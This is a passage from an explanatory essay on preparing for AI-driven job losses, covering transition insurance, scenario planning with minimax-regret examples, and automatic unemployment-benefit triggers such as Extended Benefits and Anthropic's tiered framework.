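Officials are probably no better than workers at predicting which occupations will disappear. A scheme that pays anyone who loses a job doesn't need such predictions, but if it charges everyone the same premium, workers can't learn from the price how risky their occupation is. In the three-worker example, the riskiest worker would pay a flat $10,500 instead of the fair price of $21,000, and so would have less reason to look for another occupation. From 2008 Sweden partly linked each insurance fund's premium to unemployment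 among its members. This gives workers some warning, but it also makes cover expensive for people who can't easily leave a declining trade.

Governments can also bear the financial risk while letting others run the scheme. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting people who lose their jobs choose between a state unemployment fund and one run by a union or other workers' organisation. Payroll contributions and federal subsidies would fund the scheme. Workers couldn't opt out of paying in, even if they thought their jobs were safe. The plan is also meant to strengthen unions, so people who dislike unions are unlikely to see it as neutral.

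Critics also fear that benefits would keep people out of work. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment, but that a basic income paid for by taxing AI could create the lasting dependence it is supposed to prevent. According to the article, small cash programmes tend to reduce work slightly and larger ones reduce it more. It recommends instead removing rules that make workers expensive to hire or prevent them from changing jobs.

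The Swedish evidence supports part of this objection. If a worker who earned $60,000 receives 80 percent of that while unemployed, a new job at $48,000 adds nothing to their income. With a 50 percent benefit, the same job adds $18,000. A planner who expects faster turnover and plenty of vacancies should therefore keep benefits moderate.

Discouraging people from working matters less when there aren't enough jobs. If 100 people compete for 50 vacancies and ten of them stop looking, employers can still fill all 50. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* similarly argues that the effects on work are generally limited and matter less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy for a long time. Marinescu therefore proposes insurance that encourages people to return to work after a short disruption, and an income guarantee if joblessness lasts. City Journal would presumably reply that a government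 could mistake a short disruption for lasting joblessness, and then struggle to withdraw a popular benefit.

A harder problem is that the state may be unable to tax the gains. If a third of the gain in the example moved abroad, the 40 percent tax would have to rise to 60 percent. Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries have no leading AI developer to tax. Their workers could lose jobs to software whose profits go to California. Such a country can still make everyone join a pool, and it can borrow, but it may have no growing tax base from which to repay the debt. It could tax local businesses that save money by using AI, but competition may force them to pass much of that saving on to foreign customers. The claim that a state can tax those who gain is therefore much stronger for the United States than for most other countries. Elsewhere, foreign assets may protect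 people better, whether households or the government buy them.

Finally, a government that is able to help may not do so. Leicht's prediction for the United States is fairly optimistic, because the people who fear displacement still have a lot of political power and AI companies have good reason to avoid angering them. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes a public guarantee for AI liability as the best way to cover the largest losses and the option with the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no disaster has yet forced a decision. Help for displaced workers could be delayed for the same reason.

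Proposals for public transition insurance are easy to find. For example, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, autumn 2026) offers one with estimated costs. But workers can't rely on a proposal until it becomes law, so it is sensible to save as if none will. The uncertainty about whether one will pass also gives voters a reason to demand legislation now, while most of them still have wages and can't be sure whether they would pay for the scheme or benefit from it.

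### When private and public preparation work together

Private savings and public insurance work well together when they cover different losses. Households can use savings to cover their first weeks without work, which leaves the state with fewer short claims and more money for people whose unemployment lasts long enough to exhaust almost anyone's savings. Landais and colleagues find that a generous compulsory minimum and a large subsidy for voluntary cover similarly complement each other in Sweden.

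A government could also sell protection to the insurers. In the example, private companies could pay claims up to the predictable $2,100 per member, and the state could pay the rest. The United States has a comparable arrangement for terrorism insurance. State protection would cover the common shock but would not prevent adverse selection, so membership would still need to be compulsory or heavily subsidised.

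Extra private cover can also raise the cost of the public scheme. Suppose the state pays $1,500 a month and a private policy adds another $1,500. If the extra money leads someone to spend two more months looking for work, the state pays $3,000 more. The private insurer has no reason to include that cost in its price.

Public benefits can also displace private saving, especially if only people with little money qualify. Suppose two colleagues lose their jobs, and the benefit is limited to people with less than $5,000. The one who saved $45,000 has to spend more than $40,000 before receiving anything, while the one who saved nothing gets help immediately. Anyone who expects this has less reason to save. A benefit based on past contributions and paid regardless of savings avoids this problem, but it costs more because some of the money goes to people who could have managed without it.

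Private wealth can weaken public insurance if it lets people opt out. Those with safe jobs or large portfolios gain least from a common pool, and their leaving would raise the average risk, and so the premium, for those who remained, as in the three-worker example. A compulsory scheme would prevent this while still letting them buy as many AI shares as they liked.

The displacement of private saving is worst when people expect help that the government hasn't funded. They save less because of the promise, and if the money doesn't arrive, they have neither the benefit nor the extra savings they would otherwise have had.

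## Writing scenarios and choosing policies that suit several of them

A government that agrees to carry part of the risk must design its scheme without knowing what kind of job loss is coming. It can write several scenarios, each a consistent account of one possible future, and look for robust policies, which do acceptably well in many scenarios even if they are the best choice in none.

### How planners build a set of scenarios

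Planners start with the uncertainties that would change their decision. They combine these into a few consistent futures, work out how each policy would perform in each future, and keep the policies that don't do badly in any of them.

Which uncertainties matter depends on the decision. Which AI company will win the market matters to investors but not to a benefits agency, because a clerk who loses a job needs the same help whoever made the software. To decide what to prepare, the agency needs to know how many people will lose their jobs at once and how long they will be out of work. Considering two outcomes for each gives it four scenarios, which is few enough to think through properly.

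The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the same method on a larger scale. In 2023 the office consulted more than 70 experts, chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job displacement a separate uncertainty, because how widely people use AI doesn't determine how many lose their jobs.

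In two of the new scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most of the work and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", companies push people out of most tasks, large numbers of office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. The office assumes no action by the British government in any scenario, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

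A badly chosen set of scenarios can bias the plan. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 national scenarios used in American emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew up from them. Similarly, planners who wrote only scenarios of mass unemployment would probably neglect people who find new work quickly but at much lower pay.

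### Planning for the likeliest future or for several

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, an approach that Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act". From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's list. The preparations were of little use against COVID-19 because they did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

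The alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the range of possible outcomes. Dutch flood planners and the American military both use it. The government first picks measures useful in many futures and adds cheap protection against the worst ones. It then monitors events and revises the plan when they cross thresholds set in advance. Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to emergencies such as AI-enabled cyberattacks rather than to unemployment, but the same reasoning applies.

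Anton Korinek made an early case for planning this way for AI's effects on the economy. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, compared it to investing. Someone who doesn't know which shares will rise buys several kinds, and governments shouldn't base their economic plans on a single scenario either. The article describes three:

- business as usual, in which displaced workers move into new and on average more productive jobs
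- AGI within 20 years, which makes human labour much less valuable
- AGI within five years, or by the end of 2028, with the same consequences sooner

Korinek was highly uncertain but gave each of the three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent. In the model behind them, wages rise at first in all three, and in the two with AGI they collapse only as AGI approaches. A government therefore could not conclude from rising wages that business as usual would continue. Korinek recommended testing existing institutions against each scenario and introducing programmes that could grow if necessary, such as a small basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

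Korinek also wanted teams of experts to keep revising the scenarios. Scenarios can go out of date quickly, as the British ones show. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023 but published it only in April 2025. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of software task that leading AI systems could complete in about half of attempts rose from around four minutes to 12 hours. The office replaced the whole set in June 2026.

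### Four futures for the American economy

Dynan and colleagues wrote four scenarios for the United States to work out which tax and spending policies might suit each one. The scenarios differ in how fast productivity grows, how many people lose their jobs and who gets the extra income. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the next 30 years.

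| Scenario | Productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 1.6% | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income without AI |
| Unequal gains | 1.6% | None | The top fifth of earners, from both wages and capital |
| Jobs lost and created | 1.6% | 2% | The top fifth of earners, from both wages and capital |
| Capital wins | 2.1% | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

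In the scenario where capital wins, the economy is about 35 percent larger after 30 years than it would be without AI, compared with 16 percent in the other scenarios. But people who keep their jobs gain only better public services from this, and those who lose them presumably become poorer.

These changes of a few percentage points amount to millions of lost jobs. In "Jobs lost and created", unemployment rises by one percentage point and labour force participation falls by one point. Dynan and colleagues count this as 2 percent of a labour force of about 170 million, or 3 million people. But participation is a share of all adults, who number about 270 million, so with today's population the two changes would leave about 4 million fewer people in work. If capital wins, unemployment rises by two points and participation falls by four, which would leave about 14 million fewer people in work.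 For comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

Dynan and colleagues don't attach probabilities to the scenarios, which they think would be extremely difficult. They also leave out three milder outcomes, in which AI has little effect on the economy, raises productivity most for people outside the top fifth, or makes people rich enough to choose to work less. None of these would create much demand for new policies.

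The lack of some harsher outcomes is more worrying for a planner. Jobs disappear at a moderate pace in these scenarios, so none includes a sudden jump in unemployment that later reverses. AI also makes the economy grow faster in all four, so planners can't use them to test whether taxes on the gains from AI would still cover the cost of benefits if growth were weak.

Some policies suit more than one scenario. Better unemployment insurance, for example, is a possible response to both scenarios with job losses. Other policies suit only one. If capital wins, Dynan and colleagues suggest, the government might lower the retirement age so that older workers free up jobs. In a rising tide, the same policy would take willing workers out of a growing economy and add to the cost of an ageing population. Korinek's comparison with investing doesn't hold for policies like this, because an investor can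 own a little of everything, but a country can't raise and lower its retirement age at the same time.

### What it costs to be wrong

According to Dynan and colleagues, the main advantage of waiting is that a government can aim its policies at problems that have already appeared. The disadvantage is that help may come too late. Much of the debate about how to respond to Chinese imports came only after the damage was entrenched. If the gains from AI go mainly to owners of capital, those owners may also become powerful enough to block some responses.

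Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start with a small programme, such as a modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and enlarge it if the harsher scenarios occur. They think the cost might not be large if the programme turns out not to be needed, but they don't estimate it.

A calculation with invented costs shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose the government has three choices:

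- It can wait, which costs nothing now but means that help arrives three years late.
- It can spend $10 billion on a small programme and enlarge it within a year if people lose their jobs.
- It can spend $100 billion on the full programme now, so that help is available immediately.

Suppose also that each year without help does $10,000 of harm to a displaced person, who might lose their home or have to take a job far below their skills. If capital wins, the small programme costs $10 billion to run, and 14 million people wait a year for help, which does them $140 billion of harm. The calculation leaves out the benefit payments themselves and assumes all the jobs are lost at once.

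The regret of a choice in a given scenario is how much more it costs than the best choice for that scenario. This illustrative table shows the cost of each choice in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| | Rising tide or unequal gains | Jobs lost and created | Capital wins | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 120 (70) | 420 (320) | 320 |
| Small programme | 10 (10) | 50 (0) | 150 (50) | 50 |
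| Full programme | 100 (100) | 100 (50) | 100 (0) | 100 |

"Rising tide" and "Unequal gains" share a column because AI displaces nobody in either scenario, so the difference between them doesn't affect this decision, though it would matter for a decision about taxes.

Each choice is the best in at least one column. A planner who prepared only for a rising tide, thinking it the most likely future, would wait and risk a regret of $320 billion. Under minimax regret, a common rule for choosing without probabilities, the planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the small programme.

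The result changes with the harm that delay does:

| Harm per person for each year of delay | Largest regret from waiting | Largest regret from the small programme | Largest regret from the full programme | Choice with the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Wait |
| $10,000 | $320 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | Small programme |
| $20,000 | $740 billion | $190 billion | $100 billion | Full programme |

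The small programme is the best choice if the harm is between about $700 and $13,600. People with a year's savings might suffer little from a delay, while those who can't pay a $100 bill could quickly lose their homes. The case for waiting is therefore stronger in a country where most households have savings.

The small programme is also a good choice only if the government can enlarge it within a year. If enlarging it took two years, the small programme's largest regret would rise from $50 billion to $190 billion, and the full programme would be the better choice even at $10,000 of harm.

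The cost of preparing unnecessarily matters just as much. New technology and foreign trade will displace some workers with or without AI, so some of the spending would help anyway. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues on similar grounds that uncertainty is no excuse for not enacting policies that can help workers today. If half the spending on either programme would have been worthwhile without AI, the full programme again has the smallest maximum regret when the harm is $10,000.

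Minimax regret gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one, which is a serious weakness. At $20,000 of harm, the rule favours the full programme. But suppose "Capital wins" has a 5 percent chance, "Jobs lost and created" has a 15 percent chance, and otherwise AI displaces nobody. The average cost is then $36 billion for the small programme, $78 billion for waiting and $100 billion for the full programme. Even rough probabilities are useful here, although someone who considers a very bad outcome intolerable might still pay for the full programme.

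The choice of rule doesn't always matter this much. When Mengesha and colleagues applied several rules to their AI emergencies, coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. If that held more generally, governments could begin preparing before agreeing on how much risk to accept. However, the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none more than twice, and they describe the results as an illustration.

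### Starting from the futures or from the policies

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, unions and civil society groups, starts by describing two possible futures for 2030 in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. They draw partly on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the "Slow" future, AI improves at a declining pace. More people have contract work, unstable incomes or fewer hours than they want, but the unemployment rate barely reflects this. In the "Fast" future, AI and robotics advance more quickly than they do now, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and most of the gains go to people who own assets.

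The slow and fast futures would need different benefits. Much of the harm in the slow future would fall on people who still have some work, so a benefit only for people with no work would miss it. A benefit that tops up low earnings would miss many people in the fast future because they would have no earnings.

In July 2026, 46 people met in Washington to look for steps worth taking that year in either case. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants discussing the United States favoured taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training. Participants also supported expanding existing programmes such as Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, into services that don't depend on having a job, because a fast transition might leave no time to set up new programmes.

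Participants voted for the proposals they found most promising, so the results reflect their preferences rather than how well each policy would work in each future. They disagreed about training in particular. Those discussing the United States generally wanted it in both futures, while those discussing other countries more often considered it suited to the slow one. The evidence that courses fill up and pay falls when many people retrain at once supports the view that training suits the slow future.

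Many participants also doubted that their proposals were adequate for the fast future, so a policy worth having in both futures may still be far too small for the fast one.

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, starts with the policies. It describes the many recent proposals as "a soup, not a plan" and sorts them into four groups by purpose. Each group can fall short in some futures, as the last column of the table shows.

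| Group | Purpose | Examples | When it could do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation to give people time to adjust | An Illinois law against using AI in place of mental health professionals | AI would have raised most people's incomes, or nobody uses the extra time |
| Steers | Guide employers and workers towards less vulnerable jobs | New York bills to tax companies that replace workers | The jobs that looked safe turn out to be vulnerable too |
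| Buffers | Reduce the harm from losing a job | Unemployment insurance, a right to retraining | The job losses are permanent and the support runs out |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth from AI | A shorter working week, a public wealth fund | Employers turn out to need more workers, not fewer |

The grouping helps show what a plan is missing. A government that offers only retraining and unemployment benefits, for example, has only buffers and would be poorly prepared if employers permanently needed fewer people. The grouping doesn't show which policies to adopt first, which matters because a government with a limited budget can't adopt them all. Some policies also work against each other. A brake that slows the use of AI, for instance, reduces the profits that a public wealth fund is supposed to share.

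As a next step, Brookings recommends tackling the shortage of skilled nurses and tradespeople. This looks fairly robust because employers already need these workers, so training more of them would be useful even if AI displaced nobody. It would help much less in a future with 14 million fewer people in work.

A policy that adjusts automatically can also suit several scenarios. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, used an automated method to assess 24 policies at different levels of disruption. It recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a certain level and reduces the payment as they earn more. As more people lose income, more qualify, and spending rises without a new law. The government still has to fund the payments, and a small payment might be far below what someone used to earn.

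### How scenario exercises go wrong

Scenarios are a poor test of policies if they differ only in degree. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study, illustrates the problem. By 2030, AI makes the American economy 1.6 percent larger than it would otherwise be in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the substantial one and 32 percent larger in the extreme one. In all three, jobs move from office work to other occupations, where pay grows faster than it would without AI. In the extreme scenario, pay in those occupations is 34 percent higher than without AI.

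The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, the development most likely to make a programme that retrains office workers as electricians fail, so that programme would look sensible in every one of these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they set out to compare the effects of different assumptions, not to test policies. Scenarios that differ only in degree can help planners decide how large a programme should be, but not whether it is the right kind of programme.

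Planners can also mistakenly treat one scenario as the forecast. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* presents four pathways, in which the combined output of seven large rich economies in 2060 ranges from 4 percent lower to 8 percent higher. In its "central case", AI spreads slowly enough for labour markets to adjust without a lasting rise in unemployment. A finance ministry that used only the central case would conclude it needed no plan for job losses.

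The most useful scenario can differ from one policy to another. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a model in which investment in AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to American output by 2030, and calls the lowest figure "the most decision-relevant benchmark". That figure may be a good choice for estimating next year's tax revenue, but a safety net exists mainly for bad outcomes, so the extreme scenarios are at least as relevant to planning one.

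When three scenarios run from mild to extreme, planners may be tempted to prepare only for the middle one because it looks like a compromise. The temptation is stronger because, when Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers were close to the middle scenario. Dynan and colleagues and the British government leave out probabilities, which avoids presenting one scenario as the most likely but makes it harder to judge how much to spend on protection against the worst case. In 2023 Korinek said only that each scenario had more than a 10 percent chance, which seems a reasonable compromise.

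Scenario exercises are most wasteful when they change no decision. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* describes four futures for 2030 and recommends "no-regret" strategies to businesses, one of which is "Start small, build fast, scale what works". This advice suits all four futures because it is too vague to be wrong in any of them, and most companies could reach it without scenarios.

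Even careful scenarios can have little effect if nobody turns them into a list of things to do. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British scenarios for exploring possible worlds without setting out what the government would need to be able to do in them. The Government Office for Science leaves that step to departments and encourages them to ask what each scenario would mean for their own area.

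One safeguard is to name the decision before writing the scenarios. For example, officials deciding whether a payment system should handle two million claims or ten million can agree in advance which results would justify the larger system. If they would buy the same system whatever the results, they don't need to write the scenarios.

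## Setting indicators and automatic triggers

A government that has prepared for several futures still has to decide when to act. It can wait until job losses are obvious and then pass a law, or it can pass the law now with an automatic trigger. An automatic trigger is a rule that starts, enlarges or ends a programme when a published statistic crosses a set level.

### Waiting for evidence or committing in advance

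Waiting is easier to justify for job losses than for many other risks from AI. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, but say workforce policy can respond to effects already visible in the labour market. Money that reaches a laid-off clerk a few months late still does some good, and waiting makes it easier to help the right people.

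But a government that waits has to notice the damage, agree on a response and deliver it, and each step can take years. The best-known example is the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which eliminated up to 2 million American manufacturing jobs. The most influential study of the damage, *The China Syndrome* by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in 2013. It found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in an area, government payments rose by about $58 per resident. Only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, compared with about $8 from disability benefits. In 2021 the same economists reported that the worst-hit areas still had lower employment in 2019, although import competition had stopped growing around 2010.

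A national unemployment trigger would not have solved this problem. The lost jobs were only about 1 percent of the labour force, and national unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2007. A trigger can detect losses like these only if it uses local statistics.

Congress has been slow to act even when high unemployment was obvious. The emergency benefit programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*). Congress acted sooner in 2008, but then needed 11 laws to keep extending the programme. There were three gaps in 2010 alone, the longest lasting seven weeks (Congdon and Vroman 2021, *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*). Even a short gap can delay benefits for months. In December 2020 Congress let two programmes lapse and renewed them within days, but about 185,000 Californians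 could not claim again until March (Bell, Hedin and colleagues 2021, *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*).

These delays matter less at the start of a recession, because most people who qualify can first claim regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. Annual spending on unemployment benefits rose by $98 billion between 2007 and 2009, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese calculate that at least $64 billion of that increase needed no new federal law. New laws became more important from 2010, when many people had been out of work for over a year.

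Committing early also makes it harder for people who grow rich from AI to block help, because they would have to get Congress to repeal an existing programme instead of stopping a new one.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a statistic, a threshold, an averaging period, a response of a set size and an exit rule. The American Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, has all five. It gives people more weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment in their state is high. Every state uses a rule based on benefit claims, and states can add a second based on the monthly unemployment survey.

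| | Claims rule | Optional survey rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Share of insured workers claiming regular benefits | Unemployment rate |
| Threshold | 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the past two years |
| Averaging period | 13 weeks | 3 months |
| Response | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | Up to 13 more weeks, or 20 if unemployment is at least 8% |
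| Exit | When the state no longer meets the threshold, but not within 13 weeks of starting | The same |

Averaging unemployment over three months stops a single unusual month from starting the programme, but it also causes delay. If unemployment starts at 5 percent and rises by half a percentage point a month, it reaches 6.5 percent in the third month, but the three-month average doesn't reach that level until the fourth.

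The comparison with earlier years does more harm. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. Two years later, the state would need 9.9 percent to meet the survey rule (9 × 1.1), so the extra benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen. For this reason, Congress temporarily allowed states to look back three years instead of two after the financial crisis. If AI caused a lasting loss of jobs, the rule would end the extra benefits while unemployment was still high. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose removing the comparison and adding further extensions at 9 and 10 percent unemployment.

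### How Extended Benefits stopped too early

The claims rule doesn't count people who have used up their regular benefits and moved to an extension, so when many people stay unemployed for a long time, the official figure falls as if they had found work. In Minnesota it fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020, just below the threshold, and the extension ended. Bell and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included people on extensions. In the extension's last week, 25,302 Minnesotans were receiving Extended Benefits, though many soon qualified for another federal programme.

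The programme ended this way in 33 states and territories between the autumn of 2020 and April 2021, when more than 300,000 people were relying on it. The flaw dates from 1980, when Congress stopped counting people on Extended Benefits. An automatic trigger is only a partial commitment, because a later legislature can weaken it with a technical change that few voters notice.

The rules also treat similar states differently. In December 2020 Arizona had 7.4 percent unemployment and had just lost its extension, while Alaska had 7.0 percent and kept it, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020). Arizona's rate was high enough to qualify under the survey rule, but only about half the states had adopted it. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt the rule. When the federal government temporarily paid the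 full cost after the financial crisis, 26 more states adopted it. More than two-thirds of the people who started receiving Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012 qualified because of those adoptions, according to research that Congdon and Vroman cite.

The size of the extension varies too. It can't normally exceed half the state's regular benefit period, so it would last 13 weeks in California and six in Florida, where regular benefits last only 12 weeks. No state currently has Extended Benefits, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

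The claims rule is now very hard to meet. The national share of insured workers claiming regular benefits was 1.2 percent in late June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026). In 2018, only 28 percent of unemployed people received regular benefits. At that share, unemployment would have to reach about 18 percent before claims reached 5 percent (5 ÷ 0.28). That share rises in some recessions, as it did in the pandemic, but claims can also fall while unemployment rises. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025 while the number of people who applied and qualified for benefits fell by 12.8 percent, according to NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026).

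### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework sorts policies into three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for moving between them.

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with fast turnover | Wage insurance (temporary payments to people whose next job pays less), training grants, tax credits for companies that keep workers, investment accounts for everyone |
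| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits in every state, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, probably funded by new taxes |

Anthropic chose unemployment because people understand it, the government measures it regularly and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. The company also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. The framework lacks an averaging period, an exit rule and an explanation of what should happen at 7.5 percent. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.7 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. The tiers are useful for deciding which policies belong together, but Congress would have to settle these details before turning them into a trigger.

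Anthropic also has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set. At the second tier, it would support rules that slow how quickly companies displace workers. If the threshold is too high, Anthropic can sell more AI before those rules begin. It also insists that the rules apply equally to all companies, which is reasonable but protects its market share. On the other hand, it supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their products and how this affects workers.

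### Why unemployment could stay low

The main weakness of an unemployment trigger is that it misses people who have stopped looking for work. This table applies three scenarios from earlier sections to the American labour market. It adds the changes in Dynan and colleagues' scenario to the early 2025 figures.

| | Unemployment | Participation | Adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 4.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
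| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress, 2030 | 6.0% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Dynan and colleagues, "Capital wins" | 6.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2030 | 11.9% | 62.6% (assumed constant) | 55.2% |

About 55 or 56 percent of adults have a job in all three scenarios, but a 10 percent unemployment trigger would activate in only one. That scenario comes from a model with a fixed labour supply, in which nobody can give up looking for work. In the other two, unemployment stays below the 6.5 percent threshold in the Extended Benefits survey rule.

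Unemployment could exceed the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. But even if AI progresses rapidly, the typical economist sees only about a 10 percent chance that unemployment will be above 9.9 percent in 2030. A threshold of 8.5 percent would be somewhat easier to reach, but the typical forecast is still far below it.

A late trigger can make this problem worse. People usually have to look for work to receive unemployment benefits, which keeps them in the unemployment count. One study that Congdon and Vroman describe estimates that benefit extensions raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in January 2011, mostly because fewer people left the labour force. If benefits run out before the trigger takes effect, some people will stop looking for work, and unemployment may never reach the threshold.

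### Statistics that could replace or supplement it

The share of adults with a job is a better measure of missing work than unemployment, because it falls whether or not people keep looking. It also falls as the population ages. A government can correct for this by comparing each age group with its own past:

shortfall = Σ (share of adults in age group now × fall in that group's employment rate)

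Suppose 75 percent of adults under 55 and 37 percent of those over 55 have a job. If the older group grows from 40 to 45 percent of adults, overall employment falls from 59.8 to 57.9 percent, but the shortfall is zero because employment within each group hasn't changed. If employment in the younger group then falls by three points, the shortfall is 1.65 points (0.55 × 3). The shortfall would also rise if people stayed in education longer or retired earlier, which could be mistaken for a shortage of jobs.

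Employment by age can also give an early warning, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline among young workers. But the gap was much smaller in the government survey than in their payroll data. A threshold of 5 points would have started a programme based on the payroll data but not one based on the survey. Until researchers can explain the difference, such figures are better used to prompt an investigation than to trigger benefits.

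The job-finding rate, which is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month, can reveal a hiring slowdown that the unemployment rate hides. If the labour force is stable, the two are related by

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose or leave a job and become unemployed each month, and f is the job-finding rate. With s at 1 percent and f at 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent and the average search takes four months. If s falls to 0.6 percent and f to 15 percent, unemployment is still 3.8 percent, but the average search takes almost seven months. The "low-hire, low-fire" market of 2026 may have some of this pattern. A low job-finding rate is a good reason to lengthen benefits, although it also occurs in ordinary recessions and leaves out people who have stopped looking.

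The average wage could be a badly misleading indicator. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI, while pay in office and professional occupations is 11.5 percent lower. A wage trigger would have to track occupations separately, and even then an occupation's average can rise because its lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first.

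The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, rises in the same scenario from 40 to 55 percent. In the milder "substantial" scenario it rises to 44 percent while unemployment is only 4.6 percent, so a capital-share trigger could detect a change that an unemployment trigger would miss. But the capital share can also rise without anyone losing a job, and it doesn't show who needs help. It is a better trigger for a tax on the gains from AI than for unemployment benefits.

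### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can start a programme when people don't need it or fail to start it when they do. Combining two statistics reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Suppose each statistic has a 70 percent chance of detecting a real loss of jobs and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are unrelated. If either statistic can start the programme, the trigger detects 91 percent of real losses but has a 19 percent chance of a false alarm. If the trigger requires both, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 percent, but it misses 51 percent of real losses.

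The better choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Giving a million people 13 more weeks of benefits at the 2018 average of $359 a week would cost about $4.7 billion. A false alarm can also lead people to stay unemployed longer. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) found that extensions raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points in the years after the financial crisis, even though benefits lasted up to 99 weeks. However, *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* finds that extensions raise unemployment substantially when benefits are short to begin with. False alarms are most likely while benefits are still short, before any earlier extension has begun.

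Missed alarms harm fewer people than false alarms do, but more severely. Congdon and Vroman cite a study of the years after the financial crisis, which found that families' poverty rate rose by 13 percentage points after they used up even their extended benefits. This favours letting either statistic start a modest programme, but requiring stronger evidence for a large or permanent one.

Governments also revise their statistics. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues could measure the effect of benefit extensions because errors in the first published figures had given some states longer or shorter benefits than the corrected figures would have. If 13 extra weeks of benefits start at an unemployment rate of 6.5 percent, a first estimate of 6.5 gives them to every eligible worker even when the true rate is 6.4. Under a more gradual rule, the government could add one week for each tenth of a point above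 6 percent, and the same error would add only one week.

### Deciding whether AI is the cause

A trigger that counts only layoffs caused by AI would be easy to manipulate. A company trying to impress investors might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while a company facing a tax on automation would deny that AI played any part in its cuts. Triggers, like benefits, therefore work better if they ignore why the jobs were lost.

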